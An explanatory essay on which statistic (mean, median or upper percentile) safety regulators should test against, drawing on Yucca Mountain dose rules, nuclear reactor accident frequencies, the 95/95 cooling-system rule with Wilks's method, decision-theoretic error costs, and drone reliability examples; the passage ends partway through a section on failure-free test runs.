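In 2005, nearly two decades after the NRC had adopted means, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a disputed proposal to test a median dose for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Congress had selected Yucca Mountain in 1987 as the only site to investigate for underground disposal of the country's spent reactor fuel. EPA sets the site's radiation limits, the Department of Energy calculates the doses, and the NRC decides whether to grant a licence. Congress also asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and required EPA's limits to be "based upon and consistent with" it.

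EPA's original limits, issued in 2001, required the Energy Department to show compliance for 10,000 years. The state of Nevada and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged them in court, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the 10,000-year period was not consistent with the academy's findings. EPA then needed a limit for the period after 10,000 years.

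EPA's 2005 proposed rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV*, kept a limit of 15 millirem a year (mrem, a unit of radiation dose) for the first 10,000 years after disposal. From then until a million years after disposal, the limit would be 350 mrem a year, and the Energy Department would compare it with the median of its calculated doses. The 2008 final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, kept the 15 mrem limit and lowered the later one to 100 mrem. EPA also replaced the median with the arithmetic mean, citing the academy in support.

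There is a reasonable case for using the median over such a long period. The Energy Department's model covers the decay of metal containers, groundwater movement and changes in climate over hundreds of thousands of years, so its extreme results depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Suppose 99% of the simulated futures give a dose of 5 mrem a year and 1% give 20,000 mrem. The median is 5 and the mean is about 205, so 1% of the simulations make the site fail a 100 mrem limit on the mean. If all the high results come from a single disputed assumption about the containers, whether the site passes depends on that assumption.

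But a median test could also pass a site despite a danger that is quite likely according to the model. If 51% of the futures gave 10 mrem and 49% gave 2,000 mrem, the median would be 10 mrem, far below the 2005 proposal's limit of 350, while the mean would be about 985. A regulator would seem to have little reason to regard this site as safe, even over such a long period, because people living there in the distant future would receive the high dose in almost half of the cases. It is probably better to examine the assumption behind a doubtful extreme and give it less weight if it is implausible. A median test removes the extreme's influence whether or not the assumption is plausible.

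The change from median to mean may have tightened the rule as much as the cut in the limit from 350 to 100 mrem did, and comparing the two limits alone would miss this. If doses are lognormally distributed with an error factor of 10, a site that only just met the final rule, with a mean of 100 mrem, would have a median of about 38, less than a ninth of the proposed limit. The lower limit accounts for a factor of 3.5 and the change of statistic for a factor of about 2.7. With an error factor of 30, the change of statistic would contribute a factor of 8.5, more than the lower limit does.

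The academy's advice also had legal force at Yucca Mountain that it wouldn't have elsewhere. A court had struck down part of EPA's rule because it departed from the academy's findings, so EPA had good reason to follow them on the choice of statistic even if it still saw merit in the median. The 2008 decision is therefore only modest evidence that the mean is the better statistic for every long-term risk.

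### Can the accident record decide?

One advantage of the mean is its connection to accident counts. The sum of the mean accident frequencies of a country's plants is the expected number of accidents per year. This suggests a shortcut, which is to divide the number of past accidents by the number of reactor-years and compare the result directly with the target.

Apostolakis counts one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years of operation by US light-water reactors, the standard type. This record would imply a mean of about 260 accidents per million reactor-years, with a 5th percentile of 14 and a 95th percentile of 780. He gives no median, but an exponential distribution with the same mean closely matches both of his percentiles and has a median of about 180.

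The mean, the median and the 95th percentile all miss the target of 100, so choosing among them doesn't change the result here, but using different evidence does. Apostolakis collected PRA estimates for 61 reactors, most of them made after 2005 and covering external events such as earthquakes as well as internal ones. They average 47 accidents per million reactor-years, which meets the target and is less than a fifth of the figure from the accident record.

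Apostolakis thinks that regulators should rely on the PRAs, because dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that the reactors are exchangeable. This means that they are nominally identical and operate under the same rules, so an accident at one is equally good evidence about all the others. He illustrates the problem with an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. The failure rate is one in five whichever mission it was. But if the first failed, the engineers have probably fixed the fault, whereas if the fifth failed, the astronaut should worry.

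He makes the same point with American presidents. Four were assassinated between 1789 and 2000, a rate of 1.9% a year, or 48 times a firefighter's risk of death. That rate is a poor estimate of a modern president's risk because their protection has changed so much. Reactor safety has changed too. After Three Mile Island, regulators tightened the requirements for emergency cooling water and pressure-relief valves and overhauled operator training, and the industry set up an institute to oversee how plants operate. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC required plants to prepare for external events more severe than those they were designed for.

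This is a strong objection to using 260 as the accident frequency of a present-day plant, but a less convincing reason to ignore the record altogether. Regulators make changes after every serious accident, so they could always say that the last one no longer counts, and no accident would ever be evidence against their estimates. The record also includes causes that analysts hadn't thought of, which a PRA by definition leaves out. And the 61 PRA results are point estimates, which may be below the true means. Analysts could give older accidents less weight without dropping them, though how much less would be a matter of judgment.

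American reactors had no large releases in the same 3,839 reactor-years, yet Apostolakis's distribution for the frequency of such releases has a mean of 22 per million reactor-years, more than twice the objective of 10. The 5th percentile is 0.0018 and the 95th is 120. With no events to count, the mean depends largely on what the analyst assumed before looking at the record. The distribution is so skewed that its median is far lower, perhaps between 2 and 5, and would meet the objective. The PRA estimates for 55 reactors average 4, which is also below the objective.

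The core-damage record is also too short to refute the PRAs, even if all the reactors were exchangeable. If every reactor had had the PRAs' average core-damage frequency of 47 per million reactor-years, the expected number of core-damage accidents in 3,839 reactor-years would have been 0.18, and the chance of at least one about one in six.

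## When do safety rules demand an upper percentile or a stated level of confidence?

The NRC uses the mean when it compares a reactor's estimated frequency of core damage with its guidelines, but it tests the emergency cooling system differently. This system has to keep the fuel from overheating if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The plant's owner simulates this accident on a computer and must show that the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, stays below 2,200 °F. In practice, the owner has to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such accidents would stay within the limit. Engineers call this the 95/95 rule.

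### Two different 95s

When the United States first regulated these calculations in 1974, engineers knew too little about the accidents to simulate them realistically, so the rule prescribed very pessimistic assumptions. According to *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, a 1989 revision allowed owners to use realistic models if they also estimated the uncertainty in the results. The regulation, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, requires "a high level of probability" that the accident stays within the limits but sets no figure. In a guide issued the same year as the revision, the NRC accepted 95% but barely mentioned confidence.

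The German company GRS began to use a theorem that the American statistician Samuel Wilks had proved in 1941 for quality control in factories, and it chose a confidence level of 95%. As the method spread, regulators began to ask for a stated confidence level too. People were still arguing about the wording when Martin and Nutt (2011), in *Perspectives on the application of order-statistics in best-estimate plus uncertainty nuclear safety*, traced the debate to the meaning of "high level of probability".

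The first 95 refers to a percentile of the peak cladding temperature over a population of simulated accidents. The accidents differ in things that vary by chance, such as the state of the plant when the pipe breaks, and in things analysts don't know exactly, such as how fast heat passes from the fuel to the steam. Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, a 2015 paper from the reactor maker Westinghouse, points out that the result depends on how the owner defines the population. An owner who wants to cover 95% of accidents in January should use only January temperatures. For break size, however, the owner has to analyse the whole plausible range without assigning probabilities.

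The second 95 is the confidence level, and it accounts only for the limited number of simulations. An owner who could run millions of them would know the 95th percentile almost exactly, so the confidence level would no longer matter.

Letting 5% of accidents exceed the limit is stricter than it may sound, because the 5% applies only once a pipe has broken. If breaks of this kind happened 10 times per million reactor-years, the cladding would exceed its limit 0.5 times per million reactor-years. Regulators also set the limit some way below the point where damage begins.

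The mean cladding temperature would be a poor test. If half the accidents reached 600 °F and the other half 2,300 °F, the mean would be 1,450 °F, well below the limit, even though half the accidents exceeded it. The mean works for accident frequencies because twice as many accidents do about twice as much harm. Harm isn't proportional to cladding temperature, since an accident that peaks at 1,200 °F is hardly worse than one that peaks at 600 °F. A regulator who wanted to use a mean could apply it to the probability of exceeding the limit.

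### Why 59 simulations are enough

Each simulation has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below the true 95th percentile, whatever that temperature is. If the owner draws the inputs independently for each of N simulations, the chance that all the results fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95^N. The chance that the highest result is above it is therefore

confidence = 1 − 0.95^N

With 59 simulations, the chance that the highest temperature exceeds the 95th percentile is 1 − 0.95^59, or 95.2%. With 58 it is 94.9%, just below the required 95%. So the owner runs 59 simulations and compares the highest temperature with the limit. If the highest is 2,100 °F, the plant passes.

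The method doesn't require the temperatures to follow a lognormal or any other particular distribution. This is a large part of its appeal, because nobody knows in advance how the results of a complicated simulation will be distributed.

The highest result from 59 simulations is above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Pál and Makai (2013) point out in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* that the same result is also above the 98th percentile with 70% confidence. Both descriptions rest on the same evidence, so the choice between them is up to the regulator.

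A regulator could also drop the confidence level and use the mean probability of exceeding the limit. Among N + 1 simulations, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the next one has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding all N so far. After 19 simulations within the limit, the chance that the next one exceeds it is at most 5%, on average over repeated analyses. A test with 50% confidence, which is equivalent to using the median, would need only 14 simulations. Mendizábal Sanz considers a rule like the mean test, which combines the confidence level with the probability of exceeding the limit, but prefers to keep the two separate, mainly because that is usually stricter.

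Fifty-nine draws are sufficient because the owner of the plant needs only a figure that is probably high enough, and it can be far too high. Deng calculates that a precise estimate of the 95th percentile takes 237,000 draws at an error factor of 10.

Estimating the 95th percentile takes more draws than estimating the mean at both of Deng's error factors, 3 and 10. By the same formulas, the mean takes more draws above an error factor of about 13.5, and nearly four times as many at 30.

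### What more simulations buy

Shockling measures how far the method overshoots. Westinghouse had more than 2,700 simulated accidents from analyses of real plants, and Shockling treats them as the whole population, so the true 95th percentile is known to be 1,771 °F. For each sample size, he then draws 10,000 random samples from this population and applies the method to each.

With a larger sample, the owner doesn't have to use the highest result. The third highest of 124 and the fifth highest of 181 also give 95% confidence. The first four columns below describe Shockling's trials. The last column is a separate calculation for a plant that actually exceeds its limit in 1% of accidents, and so easily meets the rule.

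| Simulations | Result compared with the limit | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Chance that the 1% plant passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest | 1,921 °F | 101 °F | 55% |
| 124 | Third highest | 1,859 °F | 62 °F | 87% |
| 181 | Fifth highest | 1,839 °F | 46 °F | 96% |

About 5% of the estimates are below the true percentile at every sample size, as the theory predicts, but the errors shrink as the sample grows. The average estimate is 150 °F too high with 59 simulations and about 70 °F too high with 181. The estimates that are too low are also closer to the true value with 181.

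The best argument for demanding a percentile or a confidence level is that the applicant bears the consequences of its own ignorance. An applicant who runs only 59 simulations has a 45% chance of failing a plant that is well within the rule, and can reduce this to 4% by running 122 more. The applicant also carries the burden of proof, because a plant is treated as non-compliant until the results show that it complies. A test with 50% confidence, which needs only 14 simulations, would be much easier to pass by luck. A plant that exceeds its limit in 10% of accidents, twice what the rule allows, would have a 23% chance of getting through 14 simulations without exceeding it, but only a 0.2% chance of getting through 59.

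A percentile of an uncertainty distribution usually creates the same incentive, unless the distribution is already so wide that widening it further lowers its 95th percentile.

Mendizábal Sanz sees the wide spread of estimates from Wilks's method as an advantage for the regulator, since it tends to push results closer to the limit. Shockling argues that the regulator and the owner should both want more simulations, which seems right. A wide spread makes the typical estimate more cautious, but it also worsens the largest underestimates, which are the ones that should concern a regulator.

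### When a second analysis gives a higher figure

Pál and Makai object in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005) that the method isn't repeatable. They replace the reactor simulation with a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is 27.7, and draw 58 values, the highest of which is about 45. They then repeat the draw 1,000 times. The highest value exceeds that first maximum in 224 of the repeats, and the largest is 132. They question whether the rule's users could have intended this, and conclude that plants need a larger safety margin.

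Pál and Makai state the objection more generally in their 2013 paper. If an owner and a regulator each carry out the analysis, there is a 50% chance that the regulator's figure is higher, which could put the owner in an awkward position. Pál and Makai concede that this is unsurprising, because it holds for the highest values of any two equal-sized samples from the same continuous distribution, but they complain that analysts tend to forget it.

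The method is designed so that the highest value will be above the true 95th percentile about 95% of the time, and in the 2005 experiment this happened in 949 of the 1,000 repeats. A second search can still give a higher figure, but that doesn't show that the first was too low, because the first value of 45 was already at about the 99.6th percentile.

If both sets of results are available, pooling them is sensible. Two analyses of 59 simulations each give 118 results, and the rule allows one of those to be above the limit. A single result above the limit in the regulator's analysis would therefore not overturn the owner's pass.

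The objection is stronger if the owner can repeat the analysis privately and submit the best attempt. A plant that exceeds its limit in just over 5% of accidents should fail, but it has just under a 5% chance of passing a single analysis. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is about 39%. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the owner to fix the number of simulations in advance and report them all.

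Pál and Makai propose a "sign test" instead, which counts how many simulations stay below the limit. With 100 simulations, at least 99 must stay below it to show with 95% confidence that 95% of accidents would. Wilks's method sets the same requirement, since with 100 simulations it compares the second-highest result with the limit. The sign test reports a count rather than a temperature, so it doesn't show the random highest value, but its outcome depends just as much on chance. Pál and Makai acknowledge a further problem, that the test's actual confidence varies erratically with the true probability and can be well above 95%.

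They also describe a device with 2,500 equally likely states, 25 of which violate a safety limit. In 55 of 100 searches with 59 draws each, they find no violation. They count these results as false conclusions that the device is safe, but it should pass under the 95/95 rule because it violates the limit in only 1% of its states. The example does show that a 5% allowance could be too generous if a few of the bad states are very bad. To reject such a device, a regulator would need a stricter percentile and many more draws. With 458 draws, only one search in 100 missed every violation.

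### More than one limit

The cooling rule also limits how much of the cladding oxidises, and an owner can pass each limit separately but fail the two together. In one of Pál and Makai's examples, one of 100 simulations exceeds the first limit and a different one exceeds the second. With 95% confidence, each limit alone is met in at least 95.3% of cases, which passes. But because two simulations exceed a limit, the same confidence level shows only that both limits are met together in at least 93.8% of cases, which fails.

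Shockling handles this with more simulations, using 93 so that the highest temperature and the highest oxidation can serve as bounds together. Mendizábal Sanz uses fewer simulations by dividing each result by its limit and keeping only the larger ratio from each simulation. Both limits hold when this ratio is below one, so there is only one number to test and 59 simulations are enough again. Martin and Nutt likewise endorse a method that tests directly against the regulatory limits. This seems preferable for a pass-or-fail verdict, since the extra simulations are needed only to bound the temperature and oxidation themselves, which the rule doesn't require.

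### What the confidence level leaves out

A confidence level is different from a percentile of the uncertainty distribution, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a rule requires 95% confidence that a plant's mean accident frequency is below 100 per million reactor-years. An analyst uses simulation to estimate the mean of a lognormal distribution with a true mean of 80 and an error factor of 10. If the simulated mean is 80, its one-sided 95% bound is about 90 after 1,000 draws and about 81 after 100,000, so the plant passes in both cases. The 95th percentile of the distribution is 300, and more draws won't lower it because it reflects what the analyst doesn't know about the plant.

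So a rule of this kind is almost the same as a mean test if it is easy to run many simulations. The 95% confidence requirement guards against running too few simulations, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about earthquakes or a pump's reliability. Reducing that uncertainty takes evidence about the plant itself.

The cooling rule's confidence level has the same limitation. Shockling says the result describes the computer model's predictions, and the model is never perfect. He tests how much this matters by adding random errors to the simulated temperatures. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 °F make little difference. A standard deviation of 80 °F raises the chance that the estimate is high enough to 96.9% with 59 simulations and to 97.8% with 181, because the errors spread out the results and raise the highest ones. A model that always predicts temperatures that are too high also makes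 the estimate safer.

A model that underpredicts temperatures is more worrying. If the model behind Shockling's data were 80 °F too low throughout, the average estimate from 59 simulations would drop to 1,841 °F, still above the true percentile of 1,771 °F. The average from 181 would drop to 1,759 °F, and the estimate would be too low more often than not. The extra simulations remove a margin that happened to offset the model's error. This isn't a good reason to run fewer simulations, but it makes checking the model against experiments more important when the sample is large. Analysts also make their models deliberately pessimistic to guard against such errors, and Shockling accepts that the final claim of "high probability" still depends partly on judgment.

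### Caution at every step

The 95/95 rule applies a percentile once, to the final result. The older approach used a conservative value for each input separately, which can make the result extremely conservative even though no one chose that level of conservatism.

If a risk is the product of three independent lognormal factors, each with an error factor of 10 (the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median), an analyst who sets every factor to its 95th percentile gets 1,000 times the median risk. This is well above the 95th percentile of the risk, because all three factors are unlikely to be so high at once. On the logarithmic scale, the widths of independent factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 95th percentile of the product is 10^√3, or about 54, times its median. The analyst's figure is at the 99.8th percentile, about 18 times the true 95th percentile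 and 53 times the mean.

Cautious inputs don't guarantee a cautious result. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, note that it is often impossible to foresee the outcome of a non-linear process, and that two approximations can each be cautious alone but not together. A low estimate of how much steam forms might be safe early in an accident but dangerous later. With enough assumptions of this kind, nobody can say how cautious the answer is. Mendizábal Sanz describes the change to realistic models as regulators replacing a very high but unknown percentile with a high, specified one. Owners still use some cautious inputs where they can't justify a probability distribution, so a plant that passes today probably has more than the nominal margin.

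Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1986 that such caution misdirects spending. For example, suppose a regulator can afford to eliminate only one of two hazards. The first kills 10 people a year, a figure well established by records. The second depends on three poorly known factors like those above, and kills one person a year on average. With each factor set at its 95th percentile, the second hazard appears to kill 53 people a year, so the regulator eliminates that one. This saves nine fewer lives a year, on average, than eliminating the first would have, and the regulator chose it only because the second hazard was less well understood.

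A defender of percentiles can reply that a licensing decision isn't usually this kind of choice, because an owner allowed to save money on a plant's cooling won't spend it on road safety. The people who live near the plant bear the risk and the owner has the means to reduce the uncertainty, so it is reasonable to make the owner prove its case. This argument supports a single percentile applied to the final result, where everyone can see how much caution the regulator is asking for. A 99.8th percentile that results from three separate choices of the 95th is much harder to defend.

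## Which costs of error make the mean, the median or a percentile the right choice?

If harm grows in proportion to the failure probability, the tester should use the mean. If a wrong pass and a wrong fail each have a fixed cost, the tester should use the median or a higher percentile, depending on the ratio of the two costs.

### Harm that grows with the failure probability

*Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple licensing decision from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. A nuclear plant that never fails brings society a net benefit *a*. If it fails, society also bears a large cost *c*. If the regulator refuses the licence, society gets some other benefit *b*.

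If the plant's failure probability is p, licensing it is worth a − pc on average. This is better than refusing as long as p is below (a − b)/c, so that figure is the natural target. If the regulator doesn't know p, the average value of licensing is a − c·E[p], where E[p] is the mean of the uncertainty distribution. The regulator should therefore license the plant when

E[p] ≤ (a − b)/c

and nothing else about the distribution matters. This is the cost-benefit reasoning that the NRC appealed to in 1986.

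Suppose *a* is $5 billion, *b* is $4 billion and *c* is $100 billion, which makes the target 1%. There is a 90% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 15%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 1.59%. Licensing the plant is worth $3.41 billion on average, $590 million less than refusing, so a regulator who used the median would wrongly license it.

Under these costs, a narrow mistake is much less expensive than a large one. Licensing a plant with a failure probability of 1.1% loses $100 million on average, compared with $14 billion for one at 15%.

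### A fixed cost for each wrong verdict

Now suppose that a wrong pass costs the same amount, W, however far the system is above the target, and that a wrong fail always costs V. Let q be the probability that the system misses the target. Passing it costs qW on average and failing it costs (1 − q)V, so the tester should pass it when

qW ≤ (1 − q)V, or equivalently q ≤ V/(V + W)

If a wrong pass and a wrong fail are equally bad, the system should pass when q is at most one half, which is the median test. If a wrong pass is 19 times as bad as a wrong fail, q must be at most 1 in 20, which is the 95th percentile test. The 90th percentile corresponds to a ratio of 9 and the 99th to a ratio of 99.

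For example, a plant with a median of 30 accidents per million reactor-years and an error factor of 10 has about a 19% chance that its true rate exceeds the target of 100. If the costs of error are fixed, it should pass only if a wrong pass costs no more than about four times as much as a wrong fail. A mean test on a lognormal distribution also corresponds to a cost ratio, but that ratio grows with the distribution's width, from about 1.7 at an error factor of 3 to 3.1 at 10 and 5.6 at 30. At all these widths, the mean test is much more lenient than the 95th percentile test.

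Fixed costs of error are implausible for reactor accidents, because they make licensing a plant with 101 accidents per million reactor-years as bad as licensing one with 10,000. They are more plausible when the harm comes from missing the target at all, for instance when a contract imposes the same penalty for any shortfall. For most reliability targets, harm proportional to the size of the miss seems more realistic.

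### Does uncertainty matter for a single use?

Suppose an operator is choosing between two delivery drones. Long experience shows that the proven drone crashes on 0.1% of flights. The new drone has a 10% chance of having a design flaw that would make it crash on 1% of flights. Without the flaw, it would never crash. The mean crash probability is 0.1% for both drones.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argues that only the mean matters for a single event, "not the median as is sometimes suggested", and that this holds for any decision someone must make without further information. The new drone's median crash probability is zero. An insurer who relied on the median would charge nothing to cover the first flight, and would lose $1,000 on average for every $1 million of cover. On this view, an operator who needs just one flight has no reason to prefer either drone.

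Many people would still prefer the proven one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people often refuse to treat an unknown probability like a known one. In a version of his example described by the economics site Econport, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of the next ball. Many would rather bet on red than on black, but many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first suggests that they think black has less than a one-third chance and the second suggests that they think it has more.

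This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg says that people who show it act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they don't expect the worst.

Borgonovo and colleagues show how a regulator could build this attitude into a test. One of their rules replaces the mean failure probability with

(1/λ) · ln E[exp(λp)]

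where λ measures the aversion to ambiguity. As λ approaches zero, the formula gives the mean, and as λ grows, it approaches the worst value that the regulator considers possible. For the new drone, it can therefore give anything from 0.1% to 1%. If the target is 0.2%, the drone passes when λ is below about 151 and fails when it is higher. At the dividing line, the regulator is treating the 10% chance of a flaw as if it were 20%.

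This rule can lead to more deaths. A regulator at that dividing line would prefer a drone known to crash on 0.19% of flights to the new drone. If regulators made the same choice for many unrelated designs, they would cause nearly twice as many crashes in total. Borgonovo and colleagues reply that it may be right to be averse to ambiguity when the risk is catastrophic. They cite a 1992 proposal by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck that it can be rational to pay a premium to replace uncertainty about a probability with ordinary chance.

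Another argument for caution is that the distribution itself may be unreliable. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) doubt that probabilities can adequately express what analysts know about rare catastrophes. If the 10% chance of a flaw is little more than a guess, the mean is no more reliable than that guess. This seems a stronger reason for caution than a dislike of ambiguity, but it calls for examining the estimate more closely, since a percentile taken from the same distribution would be doubtful too.

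### What changes over 1,000 uses

Howard's argument for using only the mean covers a single event. He also shows that the chance of a given number of failures in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. So for more than one flight, two distributions with the same mean can give very different chances of a given number of failures.

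The chance that a drone completes 1,000 flights without crashing is the average of (1 − p)^1000 over the uncertainty distribution. For the proven drone this is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so it has a 63% chance of at least one crash. The new drone has only a 10% chance, because it can crash only if it has the flaw, in which case it almost certainly will.

| | Proven drone | New drone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean crash probability per flight | 0.1% | 0.1% |
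| Median | 0.1% | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average number of crashes in 1,000 flights | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one crash | 63% | 10% |
| Chance of five or more crashes | 0.4% | 9.7% |

The table assumes that the operator replaces any drone that crashes and keeps flying. If the new drone has the flaw, it crashes about ten times.

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove that if a single uncertain failure probability governs every use, treating its mean as the true value always gives a pessimistic estimate of the chance of having no failures. For a given mean, a broader distribution, in a sense they define, lowers the chance of at least one failure.

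Strigini and Wright point out that a regulator can be in an awkward position when the chance of any failure and the 95th percentile favour different drones. Civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. The new drone is far better when judged by the chance of any failure, but a regulator who compared the 95th percentile with a target of 0.1% would reject it and pass the proven drone. They also suggest that underconfident experts may be more dangerous than overconfident ones. This is true if the experts get the mean right, because too broad a distribution then makes the chance of no failures look too high. If they get the median right instead, too narrow a distribution makes the mean look too low, as happened with the early reactor estimates.

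Which drone is better depends on how total harm grows with the number of crashes. If every crash does the same damage, the two drones are equally good. If the first crash ends the project, the new drone is better, because all that matters is whether any crash happens. If ten crashes do more than ten times as much damage as one, perhaps because they overwhelm the emergency services, the proven drone is better.

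The last case is an example of convex harm, harm that rises at an increasing rate. Lewandowsky (2014) finds the same effect in climate science, where greater uncertainty about how far the climate will warm means greater expected damage if the damage from warming is convex. The two identical cooling pumps are another example, because the probability that both fail, p², is convex in p. The pump example is consistent with Strigini and Wright's bound, which concerns the uncertain failure probability of the whole system rather than that of each part.

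The risk to a fleet also depends on whether its vehicles share the same uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 of the new drones each make one flight. If the possible flaw is in their common software, either all of them have it or none do, and the figures in the table apply. If the flaw is instead a manufacturing defect that affects each drone independently with a 10% chance, about 100 drones will have it, and the chance of at least one crash is 63%, the same as for a fleet of proven drones. The uncertainty distribution for any one drone is the same in both cases, so to identify which fleet faces a 10% chance of about ten crashes, the operator needs to know whether the drones share the source of the flaw as well as any statistic taken from that distribution.

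### When a test is worth its cost

Uncertainty about a probability also matters if the operator can learn more before deciding. Suppose 1,000 flights earn $1.5 million and each crash costs $1 million. Both drones would then average a profit of $0.5 million. The operator already knows the proven drone's crash probability, so would gain nothing by measuring it.

An operator who knew whether the new drone had the flaw would fly it only if it didn't, and would make $1.35 million on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to $0.85 million. If the flaw exists, a series of 300 test flights would reveal it about 95% of the time. If crashes during testing do no harm, the tests are worth about $0.81 million, minus the cost of running them.

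The operator can also learn from a crash, which proves that the new drone has the flaw and raises the chance of a crash on the next flight from 0.1% to 1%. Howard similarly notes that if one nuclear plant in a group with a low failure probability fails, the probability for the others can rise significantly. Grounding the new drone after its first crash reduces the average number of crashes from 1 to about 0.1, but grounding doesn't help if all 1,000 drones fly at the same moment. Passing a system on its mean is therefore easier to justify when users introduce it gradually and can stop using it after a failure.

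Learning more has no value when it could not change the decision. If the 1,000 flights earned $20 million, the operator would fly even a flawed drone, so testing the drone first would not help. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that describing the uncertainty about a probability often has no value for the decision, although analysts are urged to do it in official guidance.

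Paté-Cornell's *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996) likewise treats the depth of an analysis as a choice, because a full treatment of uncertainty can be complex and costly. It distinguishes six levels, which Abrahamsson's *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2002) describes as follows.

| Level | What the analyst produces | Use or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards | Enough when a remedy is cheap and the decision is clear |
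| 1 | The worst case | Someone can always imagine something worse |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | Common in engineering, but the degree of caution varies |
| 3 | A best estimate, such as the mean or median | Used in cost-benefit analysis, but hides the uncertainty |
| 4 | One distribution of outcomes | Combines chance with lack of knowledge |
| 5 | A family of distributions | Keeps chance and lack of knowledge separate |

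Abrahamsson repeats Paté-Cornell's warning that ranking risks by their upper bounds can give a different order from ranking them by their means. This can happen even if the analyst applies a percentile only once, to the final result. For example, a lognormal risk with a mean of 80 and an error factor of 10 has a 95th percentile of 300, which is higher than the 240 for a lognormal risk with a mean of 100 and an error factor of 3.

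A level 4 analysis of the new drone would give a 90% chance of no crashes and a 10% chance of about ten. It would give much the same result for a drone with no design flaw but a 10% chance of flying its whole season in dangerous weather. Only a level 5 analysis would distinguish the two cases, which matters because test flights beforehand could detect a design flaw but couldn't predict the weather.

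### Who makes the estimate

So far, we have assumed that the analyst reports the distribution honestly. But a developer who wants to pass has an incentive to bias the estimate, and that bias affects the mean, the median and percentiles differently.

If the developer of the plant with a median of 30 and an error factor of 10 leaves the worst 10% of the distribution out of the analysis, the median falls from 30 to 25, the mean from 80 to 40, and the 95th percentile from 300 to 132. The median is the hardest of the three to manipulate in this way, but only because it hardly depends on the tail, so a developer facing a median test can ignore the worst cases without misrepresenting them.

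The result of a mean test depends on the developer's assumptions about the tail, including how bad the worst cases are. If the new drone's developer claims that the flaw would cause crashes on 0.2% of flights instead of 1%, the mean falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. A percentile test gives the developer a reason to claim a narrower range. With a median of 30 and a target of 100, a developer whose honest error factor is 10 passes the mean test, but has to claim an error factor of 3.3 or less to pass at the 95th percentile. A percentile can also change abruptly. If the drone's developer puts the chance of a flaw at 4% instead of 10%, the 95th percentile falls from 1% to zero. Learning later that the drone is sound would hardly help to show which figure was right, because both made that outcome likely.

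A regulator might want a statistic that is less sensitive to the tail than the mean. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) describes one, the Huber mean, which lies between the mean and the median and doesn't depend on how the distribution behaves in its tails. Using it would limit what a developer could gain by adjusting the tail, but would also discard information about how bad a real flaw could be.

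Another approach is to penalize inaccurate estimates. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a penalty equal to the square of the error encourages forecasters to report the mean, while one equal to the size of the error encourages them to report the median. To encourage them to report the 95th percentile, the penalty for each unit of underestimation must be 19 times the penalty for each unit of overestimation, the same ratio as in the percentile test.

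Gneiting simulates forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what happens when the penalty doesn't match the statistic reported. One forecaster knows how the prices are generated and reports the true mean. Another always predicts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the average error was 0.97 for the first forecaster and 0.96 for the second. The first did worse because the penalty was the size of the error, which is smallest on average when the forecast is the median, and the median was less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should name the statistic or the penalty in advance. The same advice applies to regulators who ask for a "best estimate".

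Such penalties work only if outcomes occur often enough to score. A regulator could use them for pumps that start thousands of times a year, but not for core damage. For rare accidents, someone other than the developer has to examine the assumptions about the tail.

The choice of statistic also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a wrong fail costs the developer $10 million, while a wrong pass costs the developer $10 million and the public $180 million. If the developer counts only its own losses, the two mistakes cost the same, and the formula for fixed costs gives the median. If it counts everyone's losses, a wrong pass costs 19 times as much as a wrong fail, and the formula gives the 95th percentile. A developer could therefore report its uncertainty honestly and still choose too lenient a test.

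## How many failure-free runs does it take to show that a target is met?

The choice of statistic also affects how much testing a developer has to do. Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 1% and the tester starts with a uniform prior on that rate. If an agent never fails, the median of the posterior distribution meets the target after 68 runs, the mean after 98 and the 95th percentile after 298.

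### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, and that the result of one run doesn't affect another. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% bound:

95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 1% or less once 0.99^n is at most 0.05, which takes 299 clean runs. (Wilks's formula gives 59 simulations in the same way for an allowance of 5%.)

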